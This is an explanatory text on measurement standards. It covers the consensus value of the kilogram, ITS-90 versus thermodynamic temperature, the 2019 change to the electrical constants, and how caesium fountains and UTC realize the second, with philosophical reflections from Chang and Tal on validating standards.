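The average was about 8 micrograms below the consensus value in force since 2023, which was 1 kg − 7 µg. The committee's rules allow it to limit any single change to 5 micrograms, and it lowered the value by that amount. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) now gives the mass of the old prototype as 1 kg − 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Institutes have used this value since 1 March 2026.

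The adjustment changes the mass values assigned to standards, but not the standards themselves. If a national standard weighed 1 kg + 100 µg on the old prototype's scale, its certificate should now give 1 kg + 88 µg.

The consensus value fell even though the latest comparison had risen from −15.2 to −10.7, because of what had dropped out of the average. The first consensus value, −2, combined the 2019 comparison with the old prototype's scale and a 2016 pilot study, which tied the new kilogram closely to the old one. The prototype's scale left the average in 2023 and the pilot study in 2026. CCM (2022) had already noted a difference of about 30 micrograms between the pilot study and the later comparisons, so removing the study was bound to lower the average.

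This makes the limit on changes look sensible. If the next comparison repeats the 2024 result exactly, the plain average will be −12.2 micrograms. Without the limit, the world's mass scale would have dropped to −15 micrograms and then risen by almost 3. The limit does leave laboratories using a value about 3 micrograms away from the calculated average, but that difference is small compared with 20 micrograms.

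Stock and Davidson calculate a standard uncertainty of only 4.7 micrograms for the average, but the committee chose 20 micrograms because that is typical of a mature experiment and newer experiments should aim for it. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) adds that 20 micrograms is enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. The smaller figure would have been hard to defend while the two best laboratories disagreed.

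This increases the uncertainty for users at the top of the calibration chain. Before the redefinition, BIPM could calibrate a platinum-iridium standard with an uncertainty of 3.5 to 7 micrograms. Adding 20 micrograms in quadrature raises an uncertainty of 5 micrograms to nearly 21. The old figure understated the uncertainty, however, because it assigned none to the prototype. Few users further down the chain will notice either the 20 micrograms or the 12-microgram adjustment.

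### Why the cylinders are still there

The kilogram is defined by a constant of nature, but its consensus value is distributed as a correction to the mass of an old cylinder. An average of several experiments cannot be put on a balance, and the experiments took place in different laboratories and different years. BIPM's platinum-iridium working standards therefore carry the results from one round to the next, and then to countries with no experiment of their own. Expressing the consensus value as an offset from the working standards' scale also lets institutes adopt it by subtraction, without sending anything back to Sèvres.

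What has to stay constant is the scale that these cylinders maintain. Their masses may change, provided that BIPM notices and corrects the values. It therefore divides its 12 working standards into three groups:

| Group | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional use | 3 | Once every five years, after cleaning and washing |
| Limited use | 3 | Once a year |
| Current use | 6 | Throughout the year, for customers' calibrations |

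Each time a cylinder is handled, it can pick up dirt or lose some metal to wear. If the standards used more often change relative to those used less often, BIPM can attribute the difference to use and correct for it. The 2024 check showed that the masses assigned to the two most used groups were 3 micrograms too high. BIPM now estimates the drift from contamination at about 1 microgram a year, down from 1.5.

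This check cannot detect a change common to all 12 cylinders, just as comparing the old prototype with its copies could not show which of them had drifted. Only the realization experiments could reveal such a change, and so far they are too imprecise to do so quickly. The reference values have risen by 8 micrograms since 2019. This could be because all the cylinders slowly gained mass without BIPM noticing, or because the experiments improved, and PTB's correction explains some of the rise. The standard uncertainty of the rise is about 11 micrograms, so there may have been no real change.

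The kilogram is therefore no longer defined by an artefact, though artefacts remain in daily use. No cylinder's mass is now fixed by definition, so if the experiments show that one has changed, its assigned value changes, and BIPM can replace it with another object. BIPM also keeps an ensemble of one-kilogram standards made of various materials, chosen to minimize the known or suspected causes of drift. It has stopped supplying new platinum-iridium cylinders to member states, largely because the alloy has become expensive, but 45 countries already have at least one.

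### From vacuum to air

Most of the experiments realize the kilogram in vacuum, but nearly everyone who uses a weight uses it in air. A weight has slightly more mass in air because a thin film of water and other molecules clings to its surface, and some of that film leaves in vacuum. The institutes in the 2024 comparison put this *sorption* effect at between 2 and 20 micrograms for the transfer standards where they could estimate it, which is as large as many of the disagreements between realizations.

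BIPM measures the effect with two one-kilogram objects of the same alloy. A0 is a plain cylinder, and A18 is a stack of eight discs with 3.6 times as much surface. If each square centimetre gains the same amount of film, A18 gains 3.6 times as much as A0, and the difference between them grows by 2.6 times A0's gain. When BIPM let air back in after the 2024 weighings, the difference grew by 12.1 micrograms. A0 had therefore gained

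12.1 / 2.6 = 4.7 micrograms

A comparison with the working standards in air confirmed A0's new mass to within 1 microgram.

Air also lifts objects, in proportion to their volume. A stainless steel kilogram takes up about 77 cubic centimetres more than a platinum-iridium one, so air at ordinary density reduces its apparent mass by an extra 93 milligrams. BIPM puts the uncertainty of its correction for this at 2.6 micrograms, which requires knowing the density of the air to about 3 parts in 100 000. It measures that density with two further weights of different volumes, whose apparent difference in mass changes with the density of the air. Weighing in vacuum avoids the buoyancy correction, but the correction is needed again when the weight is used in air.

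Laboratories need their own arrangements for this step, and NIST has written what it calls its own mise en pratique. After a run on its Kibble balance, technicians move the weight in a sealed carrier, still under vacuum, to a storage chamber. The balance is too complicated for frequent use, so NIST preserves its results between runs in a group of platinum-iridium and steel kilograms, half of them in vacuum and half in air. NIST likens this group to a "flywheel". It then uses a vacuum-to-air transfer to pass the value to its calibration standards.

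NIST has also been developing a balance that uses magnetic suspension to compare a weight in vacuum directly with one in air, but the project is on hold. NIST's official kilogram still comes through K20, the American national prototype, with the consensus adjustment applied. Its Kibble balance contributes to the world average, like the others, but does not yet set the American kilogram by itself.

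### What would end the arrangement

The committee agreed in 2019 on the conditions for letting institutes issue their own kilograms:

- At least five experiments have standard uncertainties of 40 micrograms or less, agree with the reference value and give consistent results in two successive comparisons.
- At least three of these have uncertainties of 20 micrograms or less.
- The group includes two independent methods.
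- The consensus value, as calculated from the last three comparisons, lies within 5 micrograms of the latest reference value.

In 2021 only NIST and NMIJ had results that were close enough to the reference value and had uncertainties below 40 micrograms. By 2024 more than enough results met both criteria, but two good rounds are needed. The committee has scheduled the next comparison for 2027, and Davidson told the 2025 meeting that all the conditions would probably be met if the agreement lasted.

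The second condition may be harder to meet than that suggests. Only NRC, NIST and PTB had uncertainties below 20 micrograms in 2024; NMIJ's was 21. NRC's result was 20.2 micrograms above the reference value, and twice its standard uncertainty was 19.8. On a strict reading, NRC was therefore still outside that range by less than half a microgram, leaving only two qualifying experiments where the committee wants three. Together, the results easily pass a chi-squared test of consistency, with a value of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9, though NRC contributes more than half of the 5.5. The committee's note sets no numerical threshold for agreement with the reference value, so the committee will have some discretion.

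The last condition failed in 2023, when the consensus value of −7 micrograms was 8 micrograms from the latest reference value. In 2026 the calculated average was 4 micrograms away. The condition will hold after the next round only if the 2027 reference value falls between about −20.4 and −5.5 micrograms.

The arrangement after that is less settled. Each institute could base its kilogram on its own experiment, with its own uncertainty. The alternative under discussion is for BIPM to keep deriving an "international mean kilogram" from the comparisons, with either the present uncertainty of 20 micrograms or a calculated one well below 10. BIPM had pointed out in its guide to realizing the kilogram that an average of several consistent experiments is more certain than any one of them. An institute that used its own result instead of the average would gain independence but lose accuracy, so some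 form of shared kilogram may remain in use even after the experiments agree.

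## The kelvin and the volt: practical scales kept beside the definition

The consensus value for the kilogram is meant to be temporary. Thermometry has used the International Temperature Scale as an agreed substitute for its unit since 1927, and nobody has set a date for dropping it. Temperatures on the current version, ITS-90, which dates from 1990, differ from those in the defined kelvin, mostly by known amounts of a few thousandths of a degree. Nearly all accurate thermometers follow the scale anyway. Electrical laboratories used similar substitutes for the volt and the ohm from 1990 until 2019, when they returned to the SI.

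### A degree made from energy

Atoms move faster in a warm gas than in a cold one. Temperature reflects the average energy of this motion, and the Boltzmann constant, k, converts between temperature and energy. The kelvin's definition fixes k at 1.380 649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so warming something by one kelvin raises its thermal energy, kT, by that many joules. Metrologists call T the *thermodynamic temperature*.

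Until 2019 the kelvin was defined as 1/273.16 of the temperature of the triple point of water, at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist in a sealed glass cell. The redefinition fixed the exact value of the Boltzmann constant, k, and, as with the kilogram, made the old reference uncertain. According to BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), k's old relative uncertainty of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ now applies to the temperature of the triple point, which is 273.16 K with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 millikelvin (mK).

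Water cells agree with each other better than that, to within 0.05 mK after corrections for the isotopes in the water. Laboratories therefore still rely on the cells for the most accurate work near this temperature.

### Measuring temperature without a thermometer to copy

A primary thermometer is a physical system in which an equation connects T with quantities that a laboratory can measure by other means. In a simple gas such as argon, for example, the speed of sound u depends on temperature:

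u² = γ k T / m

Here m is the mass of one atom and γ is 5/3. At the triple point of water, sound travels through argon at about 308 metres per second. An error of one part per million in the speed causes an error of two parts per million in T, or about 0.5 mK. To measure the speed, physicists fill a nearly spherical metal cavity with gas, find its resonant frequencies, and determine the cavity's size with microwaves. Real atoms attract and repel each other, so physicists repeat the measurement at several pressures and extrapolate to zero pressure.

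Another method uses the electrical noise in a resistor. Heat jostles the electrons, which produces a tiny fluctuating voltage V:

V² = 4 k T R Δf

R is the resistance and Δf is the range of frequencies in the measurement. For a 100-ohm resistor at the triple point of water, the noise in a band of one hertz is about 1.2 nanovolts. Because the noise is random, it must be averaged over a long time. Even with a band of a million hertz and no other source of error, it would take about 17 hours of data to determine T to 4 parts per million, roughly the best uncertainty that BIPM gives for this method.

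All the primary methods of measuring temperature require great expertise, and most are very slow and need expensive equipment, often built to order, as Gaiser, Fellmuth and Gavioso (2022) explain in *2022 Update for the Differences Between Thermodynamic Temperature and ITS-90*. Methods such as measuring the speed of sound are therefore impractical for a factory that wants to check the temperature of a furnace.

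### How ITS-90 works

ITS-90 replaces the equation with a list of temperatures and a method for interpolating between them. The list assigns temperatures to *fixed points*, which are highly repeatable states of pure substances. Gallium melts at 302.9146 K, tin freezes at 505.078 K and silver freezes at 1234.93 K. Over most of the range, laboratories interpolate with a platinum thermometer, whose electrical resistance rises with temperature.

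The scale uses the ratio W of the thermometer's resistance at the unknown temperature to its resistance at the triple point of water. The scale's reference function gives W for an ideal platinum thermometer at every temperature. A real thermometer differs slightly from this function, and measurements at the fixed points determine by how much.

Suppose a thermometer has a resistance of 25.0000 ohms at the triple point of water and 27.9530 ohms in melting gallium, so that W is 1.118 120 at the gallium point. The reference value is 1.118 139. In the range between these two points, ITS-90 assumes that the deviation is proportional to W − 1:

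a = (1.118 120 − 1.118 139) / 0.118 120 = −0.000 16

If the thermometer now shows 27.0000 ohms in a water bath, W is 1.08. The deviation at that ratio is −0.000 16 × 0.08, or about −0.000 013, so the operator looks up 1.080 013 in the reference function and finds a little over 20 °C. Without the correction, the result would be about 3 mK too low.

Platinum thermometers cover only part of the scale. *The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)* (Preston-Thomas, 1990) specifies the vapour pressure of helium for temperatures from 0.65 to 5 K. Above the freezing point of silver, laboratories measure the light that a hot object gives off. Some ranges overlap, and where their definitions give slightly different temperatures, both count as correct. Two good platinum thermometers can also disagree a little between the fixed points, even if the laboratories using them follow the text exactly.

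The result is a separate quantity, T₉₀, which also has the kelvin as its unit. The text of the scale fixes the freezing point of tin at 505.078 K, with no uncertainty. The committee doesn't change such values while the scale is in force, even if later research shows that they differ from the thermodynamic temperatures. T₉₀ is therefore the outcome of a prescribed procedure, like Rockwell hardness, but its procedure is meant to approximate a quantity that is defined independently of it.

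### Two kinds of temperature in one document

The kelvin's mise en pratique lists primary methods, which measure thermodynamic temperature (T), and also recommends two defined scales, ITS-90 and a provisional scale for temperatures below 1 K. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry (CCT) accepts a primary method only if at least two independent realizations exist, someone has compared them with accepted methods, and the published description would let other experts build their own.

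The document also allows an intermediate route, *relative* primary thermometry. A physicist compares the speed of sound at an unknown temperature with its speed at a fixed point whose thermodynamic temperature is already known. Taking the ratio of the two speeds avoids some of the hardest measurements, including that of the atoms' mass. Independent experiments of this kind typically agree within 3 parts per million between 234 and 380 K.

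Machin (2022) points out that users thus have a choice they did not have when every calibration went through a defined scale. This choice can also cause confusion, because a value of "300.000 K" on a certificate is ambiguous at the millikelvin level unless it is labelled as T or T₉₀. BIPM added notation rules for this reason.

### How far the scale is off

The committee publishes the differences between the two temperatures. The following values, with their standard uncertainties, are from BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90*.

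| State | T₉₀ in kelvins | T − T₉₀ in mK | Uncertainty in mK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen point | 54.3584 | −2.21 | 0.14 |
| Xenon point | 161.405 | −7.34 | 0.27 |
| Mercury point | 234.3156 | −2.89 | 0.13 |
| Triple point of water | 273.16 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Melting gallium | 302.9146 | +3.84 | 0.34 |
| Boiling water | 373.124 | +9.74 | 0.6 |
| Freezing tin | 505.078 | +11.5 | 1.3 |
| Freezing aluminium | 933.473 | +28.7 | 6.6 |
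| Freezing silver | 1234.93 | +46.2 | 14 |
| Freezing copper | 1357.77 | +52.1 | 20 |

At standard pressure, water boils at 99.974 °C on ITS-90 and at 99.984 °C in thermodynamic temperature, rather than at 100 °C. The difference between thermodynamic temperature and ITS-90 grows by 3.9 mK over the 29.75 K from the triple point of water to the melting point of gallium, so temperature differences measured on ITS-90 in this range are too small by about 0.013 per cent.

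At the xenon point, the ITS-90 temperature is 7 mK above the thermodynamic one, an offset 27 times its standard uncertainty. Two laboratories can both realize the scale perfectly and still obtain this offset, so it does not indicate a fault, whereas a disagreement that large between them about a kilogram would. For temperatures below 335 K, Gaiser and colleagues put the uncertainty of realizing ITS-90 at only a few tenths of a millikelvin.

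### Why the scale is still in use

A scale with known errors can be more useful than direct measurement if it is more repeatable. Over most of the range that contact thermometers cover, the uncertainty of T₉₀ is still smaller than that of T, as Gaiser (2026), who chairs the CCT's working group on contact thermometry, told the committee in *The redefinition of the kelvin*. Anyone who needs T can measure T₉₀ and add the published difference. At the melting point of gallium, if the laboratory realizes the scale to within 0.3 mK, the combined uncertainty is

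√(0.3² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.45 mK

Few laboratories could do as well with a primary thermometer of their own.

The committee could instead issue a new scale, but it doesn't yet have better numbers above about 400 K. The estimates for this region still date from 2011. The estimate for the freezing point of lead, 9.21 mK, rests on a single gas thermometer in the United States. At the freezing point of gold, the results that Gaiser lists range from −29 mK (uncertainty 49 mK) to +56 mK (uncertainty 22 mK). A scale based on such data might soon need its own table of corrections, after every calibration laboratory had paid to adopt it. Long temperature records would also need care, and the agenda of the CCT (2026) meeting in May included a talk on how changes of scale affect the climate record.

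A draft recommendation for that meeting, CCT's *Criteria for the establishment of a new International Temperature Scale* (2026), lists what should happen first:

- New thermodynamic data above 400 K have uncertainties no more than twice those of realizing ITS-90, up to the freezing point of silver.
- The data come from at least two fundamentally different primary methods.
- The CIPM consults users and weighs the costs of a new scale against its benefits.
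- Researchers sort out errors in the provisional scale below 8 mK, improve platinum thermometers for high temperatures and find a substitute for the mercury point.

The uncertainty at the silver point is now 14 mK for thermodynamic temperature and several millikelvins for the scale, so more data are probably needed. Four laboratories have developed acoustic thermometers that work up to 700 or 1300 K, according to CCT's *Highlights of the WG-CTh since 2024*. Carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride are the leading candidates to replace the mercury point.

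Even then, the draft recommends a survey before any new scale. A new scale may be justified if only a very few national institutes can do primary thermometry, but there may be less need for one if many can. The decisions CIPM (2026) published in June and July do not mention a new temperature scale.

Another method is already starting to displace ITS-90 at very high temperatures. It uses certain mixtures of metal and carbon that melt at repeatable temperatures, which metrologists have measured in thermodynamic terms between about 1300 and 3000 K. CCT's *Strategy Document for Rolling Programme Development from 2025 to 2030+* (2026) predicts that this method will replace ITS-90 above the silver point, though it still calls the scale the "backbone" of traceable temperature measurement.

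Some researchers want to go further and give users a primary thermometer. *Practical primary thermometry via alkali-metal-vapour Doppler broadening* (2025) describes a device that derives T from the spread of frequencies that moving atoms absorb. Ordinary sensors drift and need recalibration, but in principle this device never does. So far it is accurate to within one kelvin at room temperature, whereas laboratories realize ITS-90 there to within a few tenths of a millikelvin. Tew, Egan and Gillis (2026) think the case for such devices is strongest in a narrow set of uses, such as long missions and remote or hazardous places, where nobody can retrieve the sensor to recalibrate it.

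### Improving thermometers with nothing to check them against

The corrections to ITS-90 exist because physicists trust the theory behind primary thermometers. Earlier experimenters had neither that theory nor a trusted scale, but their thermometers improved. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang explains how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

A mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding evenly as it warms. To test this, one would plot the volume of the mercury against its temperature, but that requires a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this circularity the problem of nomic measurement, because the instrument depends on a law ("nomic" means having to do with laws).

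Eighteenth-century experimenters found that boiling water was an unsteady fixed point, because its temperature varied with the vessel and with the air dissolved in it. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended that instrument makers put the thermometer in the steam, where the temperature was steadier. The committee could discover this with any thermometer that returned to the same mark under the same conditions, even if its scale was not correct.

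In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault applied a similar test to whole thermometers. He reasoned that an object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree everywhere on the scale once they agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees above 300 °C. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when they contained air at different densities, and Regnault adopted them as his standard.

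His test could rule out a bad type of thermometer but could not prove a good one correct, because all the air thermometers might have shared an error. A key comparison likewise can't detect a mistake that every laboratory makes. Makers of AI tests are in a similar position when two tests of the same ability agree, since they have no accepted value to check either one against.

William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, later used the theory of ideal heat engines to propose a definition of temperature that did not depend on mercury, air or any other substance. Nobody could build such an engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how gases change temperature when they expand through a porous plug. Physicists used the results to calculate how far a gas thermometer departs from the ideal. Thomson and Joule took their readings with ordinary, imperfect thermometers, but this apparent circularity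 did little harm. The departures were small, so a slight error in the thermometers changed the calculated corrections very little.

Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Experimenters start with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to develop a better one, and then correct the first. The 1990 scale developed similarly. Its designers matched it to the best thermodynamic temperatures then available, and later experiments, many of which used its fixed points as references, showed where it was inaccurate.

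### Electrical standards that were better than their unit

Practical voltage standards became more reproducible than realizations of the volt from its definition. Until 2019, the ampere was defined as the current that, flowing in two infinitely long, negligibly thin parallel wires one metre apart in a vacuum, would produce a force between them of 2 × 10⁻⁷ newtons per metre of wire. The volt and the ohm were derived from the ampere and the mechanical units. Realizing any of these units from its definition required difficult measurements of forces or of the dimensions of apparatus.

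For everyday use, laboratories maintained the volt with Weston cells, a kind of battery, and the ohm with coils of wire. By 1990, two quantum effects had replaced these standards, according to NMIJ's *Standards for the SI Base Units*.

The Josephson effect occurs when a very thin barrier separates two superconductors. If microwaves of frequency f shine on this junction, the voltage across it takes only certain values:

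V = n f / K_J

Here n is a whole number and K_J, the Josephson constant, equals 2e/h, where e is the charge of the electron and h is Planck's constant. At 70 gigahertz the first step is about 145 microvolts, so a 10-volt chip needs some 69 000 junctions in series if all of them work on that step. The voltage depends on a frequency, which laboratories measure extremely well, and on whole numbers, but not on the size or material of the junction.

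The quantum Hall effect does the same for resistance. In a thin layer of electrons at low temperature and in a strong magnetic field, the ratio of sideways voltage to current settles at h/e² divided by a whole number. The von Klitzing constant, R_K = h/e², is about 25 813 ohms, and laboratories commonly work at half that value.

Standards of this kind reproduce a voltage or resistance to better than one part in 10⁹, according to *From μ0 to e* (2020). But converting the result to SI volts required the values of e and h, which physicists knew only to about one part in 10⁷. Two laboratories could each produce 10 volts and agree within 10 nanovolts, but neither knew its voltage in SI volts to better than about a microvolt. Similarly, the best optical clocks now agree with each other more closely than any clock can realize the definition of the second.

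The CIPM responded by agreeing on conventional values for K_J and R_K. From 1 January 1990, laboratories took K_J to be exactly 483 597.9 gigahertz per volt and R_K to be exactly 25 812.807 ohms, values known as K_J-90 and R_K-90. Voltages measured in different countries could now agree to parts in 10⁹, but in a unit that was no longer quite the SI volt. An error of one part in 10⁷ in the agreed K_J would put every Josephson voltage off by the same proportion in SI volts.

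### The step of 2019

It was off by slightly more than that. By fixing e and h, the General Conference also fixed K_J and R_K. The table compares the old and new values, from BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the ampere* (2019).

| Constant | Conventional value, 1990–2019 | Value since 20 May 2019 | Effect on measured values |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_J, in GHz per volt | 483 597.9 | 483 597.848 416 984 | Voltages rise by 106.665 parts in 10⁹ |
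| R_K, in ohms | 25 812.807 | 25 812.807 459 3045 | Resistances rise by 17.793 parts in 10⁹ |

A standard with a value of exactly 10 volts on 19 May 2019 had a value of 10.000 001 067 volts the next day, although the standard itself had not changed. The value of a 10 000 ohm resistor rose by 0.18 milliohms. Values of electrical power, which is voltage squared divided by resistance, rose by almost 2 parts in 10⁷. A Kibble balance operator who still used the 1990 values would get the mass of a kilogram wrong by about 196 micrograms.

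Electricity was the only field in which the redefinition caused a visible jump. The Consultative Committee for Electricity and Magnetism, CCEM (2017), advised laboratories in advance on who needed to act. A laboratory could wait until an instrument's next calibration if the instrument's expanded uncertainty, which is twice its standard uncertainty, was at least 2.5 times the jump. The old 95 per cent interval would then still have at least an 87 per cent chance of containing the correct value. Voltage instruments with expanded uncertainties above 2.5 parts in 10⁷ needed no action, which covers most equipment. Quantum standards and the best portable voltage standards needed updated values before their next use, as did the software that controlled them.

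As with the kilogram and the kelvin, some of the uncertainty moved to another quantity. The magnetic constant, μ₀, was exact under the old definition of the ampere. Physicists now have to measure it, and BIPM gives it a relative uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The new definition of the ampere also allows a literal realization. A device that passes a billion electrons a second, one at a time, would carry a current of e × 10⁹ per second, or about 0.16 nanoamperes. BIPM accepts such devices but notes that they often have larger uncertainties than other techniques. Most laboratories therefore obtain the ampere from Ohm's law, using a Josephson voltage and a quantum Hall resistance. The mise en pratique recommends rounded values of K_J and R_K so that virtually everyone uses the same digits, and the rounding error is now below one part in 10¹⁵.

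### Carrying a volt to another laboratory

A Josephson standard needs a cryogenic system and a microwave source, so most users get the volt from a Zener standard, a box about the size of a car battery containing a semiconductor diode. The diode conducts above a certain reverse voltage, and the voltage across it then stays almost constant. Electronics turn this into an output of 10 volts, and often a second of 1.018 volts, which matches the voltage of the old Weston cell. The box keeps the diode at a steady temperature and runs on batteries during transport.

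No law of physics sets the box's exact output. The output drifts with age and responds slightly to air pressure and humidity, so its value has to come from a Josephson standard. National institutes and the BIPM also use such boxes as transfer standards to compare their volts. The first laboratory measures the box before it leaves and after it returns, then uses both results to estimate its value when the other laboratory measured it. The values in this invented example are all in microvolts above 10 volts.

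| Day | Laboratory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 12.30 |
| 20 | B | 12.75 |
| 40 | A | 12.90 |

The output drifted by 0.60 microvolts in 40 days. If the drift was steady, laboratory A would have measured 12.60 on day 20, so B is 0.15 higher. Suppose each laboratory's measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.05 microvolts and the behaviour of the box in transit adds 0.10. The standard uncertainty of the difference is

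√(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.12 microvolts

The two laboratories agree. Most of the uncertainty comes from the box, since the Josephson standards contribute only about 0.01 microvolts each. Institutes that want a stricter test have to transport a whole Josephson system.

If both laboratories had made these measurements in 2018 with the 1990 value of K_J, each result would have been 1.07 microvolts too low in SI volts. This shared error is seven times the difference between their results, but the comparison could not have revealed it, even with a better transfer standard. Other experiments revealed it by connecting the electrical units to mechanical ones.

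Laboratories still assume that the equations K_J = 2e/h and R_K = h/e² are exactly true. BIPM's values for K_J and R_K follow from the definitions only if they are. Extensive theory and experiment support both equations, but if either were slightly wrong, the world's quantum standards would still agree with each other to parts in 10⁹, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

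## The second: a definition that no clock meets exactly

The metre, the kilogram and the volt all depend on frequencies, which are measured in cycles per second, so their realizations depend on the second. The second is defined using the microwaves that switch an unperturbed caesium-133 atom between two particular energy states. The definition sets their frequency at exactly 9 192 631 770 hertz, so one second is the time that this many cycles take.

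A note from the late 1990s explains that the definition refers to an atom at rest at absolute zero. To be "unperturbed", the atom must also be unaffected by magnetic fields or other atoms. No laboratory has such an atom, so physicists calculate how far their atoms differ from it.

The number comes from astronomy. *Report from the CCTF* (Dimarcq and Tavella, 2025), from the committee for time and frequency, lists the earlier definitions. Until 1956 the second was a fraction of the average solar day. It then became a fraction of the year 1900. Because that year had passed, astronomers had to recover the second from observations of the Moon. Between 1955 and 1958 they compared it with an early caesium clock and counted 9 192 631 770 cycles per second, give or take about 20. The General Conference adopted the middle value as exact in 1967.

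### Half a second of free fall

The best realizations of the second come from caesium fountains, and about 11 are in operation. In a fountain, lasers slow a cloud of caesium atoms until they drift at about a centimetre per second, a temperature of roughly a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. The lasers then launch the cloud upwards. It passes through a metal cavity filled with microwaves, rises about 30 centimetres further, and falls back through the same cavity.

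The first passage leaves each atom in a mixture of the two states, which evolves at the atom's own frequency during the flight. On the second passage, the microwaves complete the switch only if they have stayed in step with the atoms. A laser then makes the atoms glow, and a detector measures what fraction switched. Electronics adjust the microwave frequency to keep that fraction at its peak.

A longer flight gives a sharper peak. With a flight time T, the width of the peak is about

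Δf = 1 / (2T)

or 1 hertz for half a second. That is about one part in 10¹⁰ of the caesium frequency, so an accuracy of one part in 10¹⁶ requires locating the centre of the peak to about a millionth of its width. With a good quartz oscillator as the microwave source, this takes about 12 days of averaging.

### From the real atom to the ideal one

Averaging removes random scatter but not the shifts that move the peak away from the correct frequency. The table shows the main shifts in a representative fountain, as parts in 10¹⁶ of the frequency. The collision shift and the uncertainties vary from one clock to another.

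| Effect | Shift | Remaining standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field of 0.1 microtesla | +465 | 0.3 |
| Thermal radiation at 27 °C | −170 | 0.6 |
| Gravity, 100 metres above sea level | +109 | 0.3 |
| Collisions between caesium atoms | −50 | 1.0 |
| Imperfections in the microwave field | a few | 1.0 |

The uncertainties add in quadrature to 1.6 parts in 10¹⁶. *Realization of the SI Second Defined by Geometric Mean of Multiple Clock Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the uncertainty of the best caesium clocks at 1 to 2 parts in 10¹⁶. A clock wrong by one part in 10¹⁶ would gain or lose a second in about 300 million years.

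Physicists apply the magnetic field on purpose because it separates the transition they want from its neighbours. They measure the field with the same atoms by observing a different transition that is far more sensitive to it. The correction for the field is the largest in the table, but its uncertainty is among the smallest.

The atoms are extremely cold, but they fly through a tube at room temperature, and infrared thermal radiation from its walls shifts their energy states. The shift grows with the fourth power of the wall temperature, so a quarter-degree error in that temperature accounts for the 0.6 in the table. NIST cooled the tube of one fountain to about 80 kelvins with liquid nitrogen, which reduced the shift from 170 to about 1.

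Physicists calculated this shift in the early 1980s, but timekeepers did not routinely correct for it until the 1990s. Before then, all caesium clocks at room temperature ran slow by nearly 2 parts in 10¹⁴. Physicists discovered this error through theory rather than by comparing the clocks, which all shared it.

For collisions, the operator runs the fountain with a dense cloud and then with one half as dense. If the shift is proportional to density, the frequency with no collisions is

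f₀ = 2 f(half) − f(full)

The price is that any random error in the half-density result counts double.

According to general relativity, a clock runs faster by 1.09 parts in 10¹⁶ for every metre of height. A fountain clock in the mountains still realizes the second correctly at its own location, so the definition requires no correction for gravity. Laboratories at different heights need that correction to share a time scale.

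### One time scale from 450 clocks

The definition of the second sets the length of a second but not the time of day. Keeping the time of day requires counting seconds without interruption, and caesium fountains are too complicated to do this reliably for years. Laboratories mostly use commercial caesium clocks and hydrogen masers instead, which are less accurate but keep running.

Each timekeeping laboratory, k, uses its clocks to generate a continuous signal called UTC(k), such as UTC(NIST) in the United States. This is its local version of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time. Laboratories compare their signals by satellite and send the results to the BIPM, along with readings from their individual clocks. Dimarcq and Tavella count about 450 clocks in 85 laboratories.

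BIPM then computes a weighted average of the clocks, giving more weight to predictable clocks, even if they run fast or slow. Suppose one clock gains 50 nanoseconds a day, always to within 1 nanosecond, while another gains nothing on average but wanders by 10 nanoseconds. BIPM can subtract the first clock's steady gain, so with weights inversely proportional to the square of the scatter, the first would count 100 times as much as the second. BIPM caps each clock's weight at four times the average, or about 0.9 per cent with 450 clocks, to prevent a few good clocks from dominating.

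The average is very steady, but its second may be slightly too long or too short. BIPM therefore compares it with the fountains and corrects its rate in small steps. The result is International Atomic Time (TAI), and UTC differs from it by a whole number of seconds, currently 37.

Calculating UTC takes time, so BIPM publishes the results once a month in a bulletin, *Circular T*, which lists the difference between UTC and each UTC(k) at five-day intervals in the previous month. No clock shows UTC itself. A laboratory can only predict the average and steer its own signal toward it, and the best laboratories stay within a few nanoseconds. If a radio telescope recorded a pulse by UTC(k), and the bulletin later shows that UTC was 3 nanoseconds ahead of UTC(k) that day, the astronomer adds 3 nanoseconds to the recorded time. Almost all other users take the local signal as it is.

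UTC is a calculated average, like the consensus kilogram. It would still be necessary if every fountain clock agreed perfectly, because someone has to keep a continuous count of seconds.

### Is the agreement found or made?

In "How accurate is the standard second?" (2011), the philosopher Eran Tal argues that no clock can be accurate by definition, because the definition of the second describes an idealized atom, not any real clock. Standards were traditionally said to be accurate by definition, as the cylinder at Sèvres was. A model links each clock to the definition by giving a theoretical account of how the clock's atoms depart from the ideal, with an uncertainty for every departure. The table of shifts above summarizes such a model.

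Tal gives two conditions for accepting the uncertainties that laboratories claim for different realizations of a unit. The results must agree within those uncertainties, and the uncertainties must come from appropriate models of the apparatus. Both conditions are needed because laboratories could always obtain agreement by inflating their uncertainties, and a careful model may omit an effect that nobody has thought of. By the same standard, two AI tests of the same ability would have to give similar scores, and each team would have to explain, from the way it built its test, how large a difference to expect.

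In "Making time" (2016), Tal asks why the world's clocks agree so well. Conventionalist philosophers would answer that metrologists decide what counts as uniform time, so the agreement follows from their decision. Constructivists such as the sociologist Bruno Latour would credit the institutions that work to keep instruments in line. Tal thinks both answers are incomplete. Metrologists choose the weights and the cap, and laboratories steer their signals towards UTC, so they create part of the agreement themselves. But they can only find out, not decide, whether clocks are predictable enough for these rules to work.

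The obvious objection is that the procedure is circular. BIPM compares each clock with an average that includes that clock, then gives more weight to the clocks that fit the average. If a large group of clocks drifted together, they would pull the average with them and appear excellent.

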